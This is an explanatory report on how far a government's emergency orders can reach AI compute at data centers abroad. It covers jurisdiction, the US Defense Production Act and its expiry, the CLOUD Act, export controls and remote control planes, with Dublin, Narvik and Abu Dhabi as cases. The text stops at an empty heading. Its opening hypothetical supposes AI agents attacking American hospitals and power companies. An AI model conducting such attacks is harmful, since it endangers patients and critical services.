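# AI compute abroad: what a government's emergency orders can reach, and whether allies could pool capacity

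## Compute, host countries and the reach of a government's orders

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run artificial intelligence models. Governments increasingly count it as a national resource. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among those with industrial policies to secure a supply. The chips sit in data centers, which are often in one country (the host country) but run by a company headquartered in another (the home country). Contracts normally settle who uses the chips, but in an emergency a government may want to decide this by order. Its power to do so depends partly on where the chips are.

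Suppose AI agents are attacking American hospitals and power companies, and the attack is spreading faster than people can repair the software it exploits. The US government wants to move several thousand AI chips to defensive work within days, to run models that look for the same flaws and write the repairs. American companies run more than enough chips for this, but some of them are in Abu Dhabi, Dublin and Narvik, in the far north of Norway. US officials can call the companies' head offices, but they cannot send federal marshals to enforce an order at a data center abroad.

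The problem is fairly new. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed the public cloud regions (clusters of linked data centers whose machines many customers share) of six large providers. Two of Ireland's three regions offered the graphics processing units, or GPUs, that do most AI work. The regions in Norway and the UAE offered none, but both countries have since become sites for some of the largest AI projects outside the United States.

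### Who does what at a data center

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, defines an AI data center as one or more neighbouring buildings that run specialised AI hardware and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. One company may therefore own the chips while another runs the building. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists the contents as chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Transformers, generators and cooling equipment keep the hardware running. Switching chips to new work rarely requires moving them, because different software, data and weights can be loaded, usually over a network.

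At least five parties can have a say in how AI compute is used. A landowner holds the site, and a chip owner has paid for the hardware and may lease it out. An operator runs the data center or sells cloud service from it. A cloud customer rents time on the chips. A model developer makes the model that runs on them, sometimes as the customer and sometimes through another company's cloud. A company such as Meta, which has its own private clusters, can fill most of these roles itself. In other cases, each role may belong to a company of a different nationality.

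Narvik is a good example, partly because the roles there have changed so quickly. According to a merger filing published by Norway's competition authority (Konkurransetilsynet, 2025), a unit of the Norwegian group Aker controlled companies that owned possible data center sites in the region, including the one at Kvandal, outside Narvik. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* (2025), Nscale, a London company that rents out AI computing, would build the data center there and own it equally with Aker. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, would be an early customer.

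OpenAI never concluded the deal. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 additional Nvidia chips at the site, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). By then the joint venture with Aker was over, and Nscale (2026) described itself as the project's sole manager. In July Nscale (2026) announced another company, Nordscale Operations, to manage the facility. Nscale's Norwegian subsidiary owns 51% of that company, and Nordkraft, a regional power group owned by local municipalities and a Swedish company, owns the other 49%.

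*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States and counted a company as an operator if it either ran the site's operations or provided cloud services. By that definition, Narvik has more than one operator, because Nordscale runs the facility and Microsoft plans to serve its cloud customers from the chips it rents there. A US order to Microsoft would therefore reach a tenant. Microsoft could presumably change what its rented chips are doing, within the terms of its lease, but it would still need a Norwegian company to keep the building running.

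The split is different in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is to build a very large campus and operate it with American partners. The plan, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), reserves the compute for the big US cloud companies and other approved providers. One part of the campus is still under construction, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. The UAE is revising the larger plan after a war in which Iranian drones damaged data centers in the region, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

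Dublin is the more ordinary case, with many customers sharing a public cloud. An order to free a few thousand chips there could displace a large number of businesses, many with no connection to the country that issued it.

### Three ways of counting a country's compute

A government can count the compute on its soil, the compute its companies run, or the compute its users rent. Lehdonvirta and colleagues count by location, arguing that a state is better placed to impose rules on infrastructure inside its borders. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a later paper by the same researchers (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), also examines which country's companies own the data centers. According to a passage quoted in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, compute sovereignty is highest when a data center is on a country's territory and a domestically owned provider operates it. European policy has also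 moved toward taking ownership into account. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty, and Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* explains that each sets a different standard for European ownership as well as location.

Hawkins and colleagues also look at the nationality of the companies that design the chips. A government can learn a good deal from this about its future supply, but much less about what the installed chips will be doing next week. In a crisis, it is more useful to know who is renting the chips, but this is also the hardest thing to find out. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed industry experts, none would or could say how many GPUs the large providers had in each region, let alone who was using them.

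A hypothetical site near Dublin shows how far the counts can diverge. An American company runs the site and owns its 100,000 chips. It rents 60,000 to a French model developer and 10,000 to Irish firms, and keeps 30,000 for its own services.

| Country | On its soil | Run by its companies | Rented or used by its companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 100,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |
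| United States | 0 | 100,000 | 30,000 |

A country's *nominal compute* is all the compute located there or owned, run or rented by its companies. At a site with 100,000 chips, Ireland and the United States can each claim all of them and France can claim 60,000, for a total of 260,000. If an Emirati fund owned the hardware and leased it to the American operator, the UAE could claim all 100,000 too. Nominal figures therefore can't be added up to find how much compute a group of allies has unless someone first removes the double counting.

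### Making a rule and enforcing it

Each of those claims has some basis in law. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, property and conduct. Richardson and colleagues describe its main grounds as they apply to data centers, following the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a standard legal reference work.

Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens inside its borders. Ireland can therefore regulate the invented site in Dublin, whoever runs it. The nationality principle gives a state authority over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, so the United States can make rules for the American operator's conduct there. Richardson and colleagues call operators "jurisdictional hooks" for this reason. The United States and China already have laws requiring their companies to hand over data on request,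 wherever they store it. Large companies usually work abroad through local subsidiaries, which complicates matters because a subsidiary registered in Ireland is also an Irish company.

The effects principle, which Richardson and colleagues treat as part of the territorial principle, covers conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. If the attackers in the opening case were renting chips in Dublin to break into American hospitals, the United States would have a strong claim to forbid it. The principle gives little support to the government's other aim, because chips in Dublin that are recommending films to Europeans have no substantial effect on an American hospital. It would be a stretch to count the failure to use them to help the hospital as such an effect.

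A provider can also face legal demands from a country where it neither has its headquarters nor holds the data in question. *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) cites *King v. OVH*, in which a provider headquartered in the EU faced a Canadian demand to produce data it held there.

A government that claims authority over compute abroad may still be unable to exercise it. Lawyers distinguish *jurisdiction to prescribe*, the right to make rules for conduct, from *jurisdiction to enforce*, the right to compel obedience by force or seizure. A state's right to make rules can extend to its own companies abroad, but it has no right to enforce them there unless the other state consents. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that laws aimed at computing infrastructure abroad are hard to enforce and that other states may contest them. Richardson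 and colleagues argue that whether a claim turns into control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

In the hypothetical case, Washington could fine the American operator, prosecute its executives or seize its property in the United States, but only Irish authorities could lawfully enter the Dublin site by force. Irish authorities may also be able to issue their own orders, since Brookings warns that host governments may have powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations. The operator could then face contradictory orders, each lawful in the country that issued it.

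A border is less of an obstacle to a government's orders than it may seem, because an operator can start, stop and assign its machines from another country through software called a *control plane*. If the engineers who can reassign chips in Dublin are in Seattle, the US government can enforce an order against them on American soil, and the order takes effect in Ireland without any American official going there. Ireland might well object that this is no different from sending one. It would also still have the building, the staff and the power supply within its reach, so it could stop the work if it were determined to.

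### Stopping work and assigning new work

How much this matters depends on what the government orders. A *cut-off order* requires a company to stop supplying a service, chip or model, while a *redirection order* requires it to give working capacity to a new user or purpose.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two of its models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models the same day for every customer, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely legal basis, since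 the act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had often used that power over chip sales to China, but never so broadly. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that by 1 July the department had lifted the restrictions and Anthropic had restored access.

A single letter to one company was enough to withdraw a service worldwide within hours, without any foreign government's agreement. But the letter did not give Washington the use of any chips. To provide that, the operator would have had to clear other customers' jobs off the machines, load the defenders' models and data, and keep the site powered, staffed and connected for as long as the work lasted. A foreign landlord, customer or regulator could delay any of these steps. The government might also hesitate to send model weights to a site it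 does not control, since foreign intelligence services may try to steal them, according to Brookings.

There are also technical limits. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that chips that excel at one task may do poorly at another, and that some cloud regions have GPUs for only a few customers. These limits would hamper the defensive work imagined here less than they would hamper training a new model, because many copies of an existing model can search different pieces of software at scattered sites.

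*Reachable compute* is the part of nominal compute that a government could lawfully and in practice direct to new work during a crisis. At the invented site, the United States has 100,000 nominal chips. If Ireland forbids any change, the United States can reach none of them. If Ireland tolerates a change but will not let the operator break its contracts, the United States can reach at most the 30,000 that the operator uses itself. The figure approaches 100,000 only if Ireland consents and the customers cooperate. France might also be able to reach some of the compute, although it neither hosts nor runs the site, because its developer already decides what runs on 60,000 chips. If the lease allows it, the French government could ask the developer to do defensive work there without giving the operator any order.

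A government like the one in the opening case needs to know how much of its nominal compute an emergency order would reach, both at home and through its companies abroad. It can conclude very little from the nominal total alone. If the compute within reach is less than the crisis requires, the government also needs to know whether allies could make up the difference within days or weeks by pooling, which means placing some of their own compute under agreed rules for common use.

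## Emergency orders on compute at home, and where their force ends

The main US law for redirecting chips inside the country is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for purposes ranging from missile production to deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Act lets the government place a *rated order*, a contract that a US supplier must fill before its other work. In the hospital attack, the contract would be for time on several thousand chips.

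### How a rated order would work

An official must first find in writing that a programme is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950), as later amended, defines national defense to cover much more than the armed forces. The definition includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, such as computer systems whose loss would seriously damage national security or public health. Repairing the software of hospitals and power companies under attack would easily qualify.

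Three departments share the job of making this finding, according to *Subpart H—Special Priorities Assistance* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The Department of Defense handles military requests, the Department of Energy handles energy requests, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, handles requests about infrastructure. Requests for the power companies' work might therefore go to a different department from requests for the hospitals' work.

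The authority to rate an order comes from the Commerce Department. Executive Order 13603, issued in 2012, assigned food, energy, health resources, civil transport and water to other departments and left Commerce with almost everything else, which would include computing. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS). According to BIS's question-and-answer guide for companies, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)*, a buyer needs written authorisation to rate an order, and the contract must then include the rating, the delivery dates, a signature and a statement certifying the order for national defense. Orders rated DX take priority over those rated DO, and both take priority over ordinary commercial orders.

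A supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, which is far too slow for a fast-spreading attack. For emergency preparedness, *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the buyer set a shorter limit by adding a sentence to the order. The rule Commerce adopted in 2014 allows a limit as short as six hours if the hazard has already struck.

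The supplier must accept every rated order unless an exception applies, and it may not charge more than it would for comparable work, according to FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*. If it cannot meet the requested delivery date, or if doing so would make it late on an earlier rated order of the same or higher grade, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may also refuse a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale, or an order for something it doesn't supply.

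Another exception lets a supplier refuse to sell something it makes or acquires only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. A developer that has never rented out its private training cluster could perhaps rely on this exception, but a public cloud company could not, because it routinely rents out its chips.

Suppose such a company has 10,000 suitable chips in Virginia. Commercial customers are using 5,000, an earlier DO order takes up 3,000 and 2,000 are idle. If the government places a DO order for 4,000, the company can use the idle chips but must take the other 2,000 from commercial customers. If the order is for 8,000, the company can supply only 7,000 on time, because it has to protect the earlier DO order. With a DX rating, the government would also get the last 1,000, taken from the earlier DO order. According to BIS, the supplier has to disturb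 other customers only when it can't otherwise meet the required date.

The government pays for what it uses, and the price can include the extra costs of meeting its deadline. The eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings* also requires the cloud company to pass the rating on to suppliers whose goods or services it needs to fill the order. The owners of any chips or buildings it leases could therefore receive rated orders too, as could the firm that repairs the cooling. Because the Act excludes employment contracts, officials can use a rated order to put their computing job ahead of others but not to make an engineer come in and run it.

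Displaced customers may want compensation, but the Act protects anyone who complies with an order from liability for resulting damages or penalties, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A supplier that wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison for those responsible, or both. The fine is trivial for a cloud company, but the President can also ask a federal court to enforce the order, and executives are unlikely to defy a judge.

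### Priorities and allocations

Rated orders use the Act's *priorities* power, which lets the President decide whose contract comes first. The same section gives the President a broader *allocations* power, to distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions national defense requires. Under DPAS, Commerce can tell a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, to take or stop a specific action, or to limit how much of a resource goes to a particular use. For instance, Commerce could tell every large cloud company to hold back 5% of its American GPUs before knowing which agency would need them. It could probably also reach private clusters with this power, including those that the own-use exception protects from rated orders.

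Presidents have used allocations much more sparingly. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, FEMA used the power to stop exporters from sending scarce masks and gloves abroad without its approval. Before using either power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. A plan to ration GPUs across the economy might amount to such control, but a contract for a few thousand chips would fall far short of it.

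Neither power transfers ownership. The original Act let the government requisition property, but that authority ended in 1953 and Congress has since repealed it. So the government can claim time on a company's chips while the order lasts, but the company still owns and operates them.

The Act's best-known uses involve goods, but it clearly covers services too. The U.S. Congress defined services to include any effort needed for national defense programmes, and facilities to include services relating to the use of a building. Cloud computing seems to fit both definitions, so a court would need a strong reason to exclude it, and none is obvious.

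The Act may also help with the more basic problem of finding the chips. The President can demand information and records from companies, and inspect their premises, to the extent needed to enforce or administer the Act. President Biden relied on the Act in October 2023 when he ordered companies to report very large AI clusters and training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the power behind it remains. Cloud companies that won't tell researchers how many GPUs they have in each region would find it much harder to refuse the Commerce Department.

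### The threat to use the Act on Anthropic

In February 2026, some months before it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, the government came close to testing how far the Act covers AI services. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. His department threatened to compel it under the Act and to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats were contradictory, because the department was treating Claude as essential to national security and Anthropic as a danger to it.

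Anthropic did not concede. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using its products and went ahead with the supply chain label. It did not invoke the Act, so the dispute produced no court ruling on the Act's reach. But the dispute showed that senior officials thought they could demand a commercial AI model under a 1950 law on industrial production, and the legal arguments it raised also apply to compute.

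If the Pentagon had wanted only priority over other customers for a service Anthropic already sold, on the usual terms, it would have had a strong case. But it wanted different terms, and a supplier may refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular ones. Lawyers could argue about whether a ban on certain uses is a regular term of sale or a way of choosing among the government's purposes.

A demand to retrain the model would have been even harder to justify. BIS considers a comparable case, in which a supplier has changed the specification of a raw material and a customer wants the old version. BIS says that it cannot compel a company to produce an item the company does not supply, and that it would need the details to decide whether the two versions are the same item. A model without its safeguards could well count as a new product.

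Requests for computing time raise fewer of these problems. Cloud companies already rent machines to customers who bring their own software, and the defenders in the hospital case would be asking for the same service sooner. The problems would return if they needed something the company had never offered, such as an isolated cluster secure enough for secret model weights.

### Rated orders at the border

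BIS applies the rated-order system to every entity physically located in the United States, whoever owns it, and excludes the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A rated order therefore binds an Emirati-owned data center in Texas but not an American-owned one in Dublin. Under the regulation's sections on Canada and on other countries, priority ratings "have no legal authority outside of the United States".

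Commerce wrote that regulation and could rewrite it, and the President might try to issue an order directly under the Act. Either action would face the *presumption against extraterritoriality*, under which American courts assume that a federal law applies only inside the country unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. Courts reason that Congress usually has domestic matters in mind and that judges should not accidentally create conflicts with foreign law. The presumption is a rule for interpreting laws, so it doesn't limit Congress's power to extend them abroad.

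American nationality is not enough to overcome the presumption that federal laws apply only within the United States. In *Foley Bros. v. Filardo* (1949), the Supreme Court refused to apply a federal law on the eight-hour day to an American contractor's work in Iraq and Iran, even though the contract was with the US government. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), it refused to apply the federal ban on employment discrimination to an American company's treatment of an American employee in Saudi Arabia. Congress amended the discrimination law the same year to cover such cases.

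The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). Judges look first for a clear sign that Congress meant the law to apply abroad. The Defense Production Act contains little to help the government here. The President can impose a contract on "any person" capable of performing it, but the Court has held that general words like "any" do not overcome the presumption that a law applies only within the United States. The Act's opening statement of policy refers to the "domestic industrial base". Where Congress wanted to include foreign businesses, it named the countries. The Act's rules on financial aid for industry, for example, treat some companies in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom as domestic.

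When a law gives no clear sign that it applies abroad, judges ask what conduct it is mainly about and whether that conduct took place in the United States. The government could argue that it did, because the company that received the order is in Seattle and its staff decide there whose work comes first, even on the machines in Dublin. It could add that if the order is for 5,000 chips and doesn't specify where they should be, the company should have to use all the chips it controls to fill it.

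BIS has considered whether a company in the United States that has accepted a rated order can place a rated order with its own foreign subsidiary for items it needs. BIS says the subsidiary would not have to comply, though it might honour the order as company policy, which would be "a business decision". This doesn't quite settle the matter for compute, because a company might run a foreign site directly, without a subsidiary, or reassign the machines from the United States without the subsidiary's staff doing anything.

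Even then, the government would probably lose. The Defense Production Act gives priority to the *performance* of a contract, and a chip in Dublin does its work in Ireland, using Irish electricity and displacing whoever was using it. A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in 2016, when prosecutors with a warrant wanted emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland and could retrieve from the United States. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but Congress made it moot in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which expressly covers data that American providers hold abroad. The appeals court's reasoning is therefore not binding across the country. But the CLOUD Act shows that Congress can expressly extend a law to servers abroad, and it has not done so for the Defense Production Act.

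BIS warns that if a company chose to help anyway, the Act's protection against damages claims would not cover its foreign subsidiary. If the hypothetical site near Dublin took 60,000 chips away from its French customer to fill an American order, the customer could sue in Ireland, where the American rating would be a weak defense.

Foreign chips can still help indirectly. The company could fill the whole order in Virginia and offer its displaced American customers space in Dublin or Narvik. The defenders would then get their chips without any order taking effect in Ireland or Norway. This works only if the foreign sites have room and the customers can legally move their data. For direct help, the Pentagon can ask companies for priority in countries with a security of supply arrangement, a bilateral understanding between defence ministries. The current regulation lists Norway, but not Ireland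 or the UAE.

### The 3M respirators

In April 2020, when hospitals were running short of N95 respirators, masks that filter out fine particles, the government tried to obtain more from an American company's foreign plants. On 2 April, President Trump directed FEMA to use its authority under the Defense Production Act to acquire as many as it needed from "any appropriate subsidiary or affiliate" of 3M, the Minnesota company that was the largest American producer. Read literally, the order covered 3M's companies abroad.

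3M described a narrower arrangement the next day. The government had invoked the Act to put FEMA's orders for respirators first, but had only requested that 3M bring in more from its overseas operations. 3M had already obtained China's permission to export 10 million respirators to the United States. Officials had also asked the company to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected that health workers there depended on its supplies, and that other countries might retaliate by holding back their own, which would leave the United States with fewer respirators than before.

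On 6 April the two sides announced an agreement under which 3M would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from its plant in China, and keep supplying Canada and Latin America. The administration promised to help remove export and regulatory obstacles.

No court ruled on whether the President's order bound the foreign plants, but the parties' behavior is still informative. Despite the order's sweeping wording, they relied on 3M's agreement and the Chinese government's permission for production abroad. The threat of compulsion at home may have made 3M more willing to agree, and the same could happen with a cloud company that depends on federal contracts.

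The comparison with compute is imperfect, because respirators have to pass through customs. China could have stopped the shipments at a port without acting against 3M's factory. The results of a computation leave over a cable, usually mixed with much other traffic, so a host country that objected would have to act against the site, its connections or the company. It also might not learn what the chips were doing until the work was finished.

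### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count. The powers lapsed in October 2025 and returned in November, when Congress extended them to 30 January 2026. A defence law passed in December 2025 moved the date to 30 September 2026.

Congress next renewed the Act in a stopgap funding law. Section 2004, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moves the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, the day the law's temporary funding for federal agencies also runs out. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that the bill became law on 2 September. In early December 2026 the Act is therefore still in force, but it will expire within days unless Congress renews it again.

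If the attack on the hospitals had begun in October 2025, the government could not have used the Act to place new rated orders for compute. Some parts of the Act would have remained in force, including the authority for voluntary agreements with industry and the liability shield for companies that obey orders, because they have no end date. The shield would have been of limited use, though, without the power to issue new orders. The government could still have bought cloud time like any other customer, and companies might well have volunteered it.

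A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. It would also narrow them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The President could use the priorities power only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Today the President need only judge an order necessary or appropriate for national defense. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

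The new condition would make little difference in a sudden crisis, because a president can declare a national emergency quickly. It would matter more in a dispute like the one with Anthropic, where the Pentagon wanted better terms from a supplier and there was no declared emergency over AI. The changes to the priorities power that the Congressional Research Service describes would affect when the President may use it and who coordinates it, but would not extend it to sites abroad.

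### Other American powers over property and communications

If the Act lapsed, the President would need another law to take over a data center. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without such a law. Several laws allow something of the kind, but none fits compute well. The Military Selective Service Act, for example, lets the President order goods for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. It was written for factories and refers to articles and materials, so it applies awkwardly to time on a chip.

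The Communications Act of 1934 lets the President take control of wire communication facilities, with compensation, after proclaiming a state or threat of war. A data center's network links might qualify, but it is much less clear that its processors would. The power covers only facilities within US jurisdiction. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most American sanctions, the President can direct the use of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. This could apply to a foreign-owned cluster in Texas. Here too, either the property or the people dealing in it must be subject to US jurisdiction.

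Besides the liability shield, the Defense Production Act's provision for voluntary agreements also survives and could help. It lets competing companies plan together to meet a threat to national defense, and gives those that follow the rules a defence against antitrust charges. Cloud companies could use such an agreement to decide who would free which chips and who would take in the displaced customers. The ordinary procedure is slow. Officials must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before they approach companies, and give seven days' public notice of meetings at which the agreement is drafted. The U.S. Congress lets officials bypass the first step when an event has damaged or destroyed critical infrastructure, if the President personally finds the agreement necessary.

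Because such an agreement is voluntary, companies could offer machines in Dublin or Narvik as well as in Virginia. But the antitrust defence applies only to American federal and state law, so if the companies' plan affected customers in Europe, they would still have to answer to European competition authorities.

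## Orders to the company that runs a foreign site

A rated order has no legal force in Dublin, but the American company that runs a site there has executives, bank accounts and federal contracts in the United States. The US government can threaten these if the company disobeys, and several bodies of American law rely on that threat. Nearly all of them forbid a company to do something or require it to hand over information. In the hospital case, the government wants a company to do new work on its machines abroad, which is a much less common demand.

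### Which companies a rule binds

Some American rules cover only the parent company, while others also cover the local subsidiary that may hold the site. Ordinary US sanctions, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, apply to "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. An American company's foreign branch counts because it is legally the same company, but a subsidiary registered in Ireland does not.

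The Cuba sanctions go further. They rest on an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and treat any company that Americans own or control as subject to US jurisdiction, wherever it is registered. In 2012 Congress also extended the Iran trade ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and made the American parent pay the penalty. If an Irish subsidiary sells to Iran, the US government can therefore collect the fine from the parent in the United States.

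These two designs differ less for cloud companies than they appear to, because ordinary sanctions generally also forbid US persons to approve or assist a deal they could not make themselves. Engineers in Seattle who manage the Irish subsidiary's machines would be helping it serve a sanctioned customer, so the subsidiary could lawfully keep that customer only if it could do the work without them.

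European rules resemble the ordinary American ones. British sanctions bind British citizens and companies anywhere, but not a British company's foreign subsidiaries. EU sanctions are similar, although since 2024 EU parent companies have had to use their best efforts to stop subsidiaries outside the EU from undermining the sanctions on Russia. At Narvik, a British sanction would bind Nscale in London but would not directly bind the Norwegian company that manages the facility.

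All of these rules are prohibitions, so a subsidiary can comply by doing nothing. A president who wanted to compel action might rely on the emergency powers act, which provides for directing the use of property in which a foreigner has an interest. At the hypothetical Dublin site, the French developer's lease on 60,000 chips is arguably such an interest, and the American operator is subject to US jurisdiction. Presidents have mostly used the act to freeze assets and forbid transactions, so a court would have little precedent for judging an order to use a French customer's leased chips for American hospitals.

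### What the CLOUD Act reaches

The CLOUD Act requires communications and cloud providers subject to US jurisdiction to preserve, back up or disclose customer data in their possession, custody or control, and it expressly covers data held abroad. The government still needs the same legal process as for data held in the United States, which for the contents of files is usually a search warrant from a judge.

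A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the demand if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure could break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. For other countries, the provider has to rely on judges' general willingness to avoid conflicts with foreign law.

This would help if the attackers were renting chips in Dublin. Investigators could obtain the account details, payment records and stored files, including the attacking agents' code. If lives were at risk, a separate provision would let the provider hand over the data voluntarily, without a warrant.

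But the Act gives the government no right to use the machines. A warrant for the attackers' files would not let officials load their own model onto the attackers' chips, let alone onto another customer's. It would not get them an inventory of idle GPUs either, because that is the provider's business information and does not concern any particular customer. Commerce could more plausibly ask for the inventory under the Defense Production Act.

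Richardson and colleagues suggest that governments could have operators abroad keep records, verify AI companies' commitments about their use of compute, and enforce regulations. An operator could do all of this without giving the government any computing time.

### Rules that follow the chips

American rules can also apply to the hardware itself when it is abroad. US export controls may require a company to get a licence to ship an advanced AI chip from the United States, to send it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to a new user within the same country. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends these controls to some goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology, or in factories that depend on American equipment. The rule matters a great deal for leading AI chips because Taiwanese factories make most of them.

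The rule dates from 1959 and for decades covered mainly military goods and satellites. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to stop foreign factories from supplying Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and later administrations have applied it to many more buyers. Some versions cover only products the government considers sensitive, such as chips above set levels of performance. The widest versions cover almost any product if the buyer is on a particular list and the factory used certain American technology or equipment. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei ordinary hard drives made abroad with such equipment.

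Critics argue that the widest versions of the rule exceed international law. A state may make rules for foreigners' conduct abroad when that conduct threatens its security, and international tribunals usually let governments judge their own security needs. But a government must invoke security in good faith, and a World Trade Organization panel has warned states against relabelling trade interests as security interests. A government would struggle to describe an ordinary hard drive as a security threat. Washington also weakened its case by suspending an extension of the rule to thousands of affiliated companies as part of a trade deal with China.

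This is a good argument about hard drives but a much weaker one about AI chips, which the United States has singled out for their military and intelligence uses. Even where the argument is right, foreign governments have no effective court where they can make it. Companies tend to obey because they need American technology and customers.

The bigger problem for a government that wants computing time is that export controls apply to transfers. A customer who rents time on a chip in Dublin never receives the chip, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Washington could block the site from getting replacement chips, parts and some software, but the installed chips would keep running. It has more influence where an operator needs a licence and must accept conditions to get one, as in the Gulf.

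### Running machines from another country

An operator's control plane, the software it uses to manage its machines, gives it more direct control over a foreign site than any of these laws do. An engineer, or a program that schedules jobs, sends an authenticated command to this software. The software passes the command to a small supervisory program on each machine, which ends the current job, clears the memory, loads new software and connects the machine to the right storage and network. No one has to touch the hardware. To cut off a customer, the operator only has to cancel the customer's credentials or end the customer's jobs.

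The software that manages a foreign site may run in the host country, but it often depends on systems elsewhere. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's northern Virginia region disrupted some functions that its customers use worldwide, including updates to user permissions. The outage suggests how much administering a foreign site can depend on machines in the United States.

A host country or a cautious customer can weaken this hold. If only local staff have the credentials to change what the machines do, head office has to persuade people who live under the host's law. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud in Germany has staff in the EU and is meant to keep working if it loses contact with the rest of Amazon. But Amazon still owns it, so an American order to the parent company would put its managers in a difficult position. Local ownership weakens the hold further. Bleu, a cloud company owned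 by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's software in France. The US government could order Microsoft to stop sending updates, but Microsoft could not simply reassign Bleu's machines.

Customers often ask to keep their own encryption keys locally as a safeguard for sovereignty, but the keys would do very little against a redirection order. If a French customer keeps the keys to its files, the operator can't read the files and may have nothing intelligible to give American investigators. The operator can still stop the customer's job, wipe the chips and load another job, because new work doesn't need the old data.

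A company can cut off services to a foreign customer remotely, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was keeping a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Microsoft acted after it reviewed its own business records, without looking at the customer's files, and found support for parts of the report.

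An American company withdrew services in a Dutch data center from an Israeli military customer under its own terms of service. It acted without a government order and didn't need help from the Dutch or Israeli authorities. A US order to do the same would presumably have worked at least as fast. However, the Guardian reported that the customer had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. A slow cut-off gives the customer time to move elsewhere, and the operator can't take back data the customer has already copied.

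### The cut-off of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

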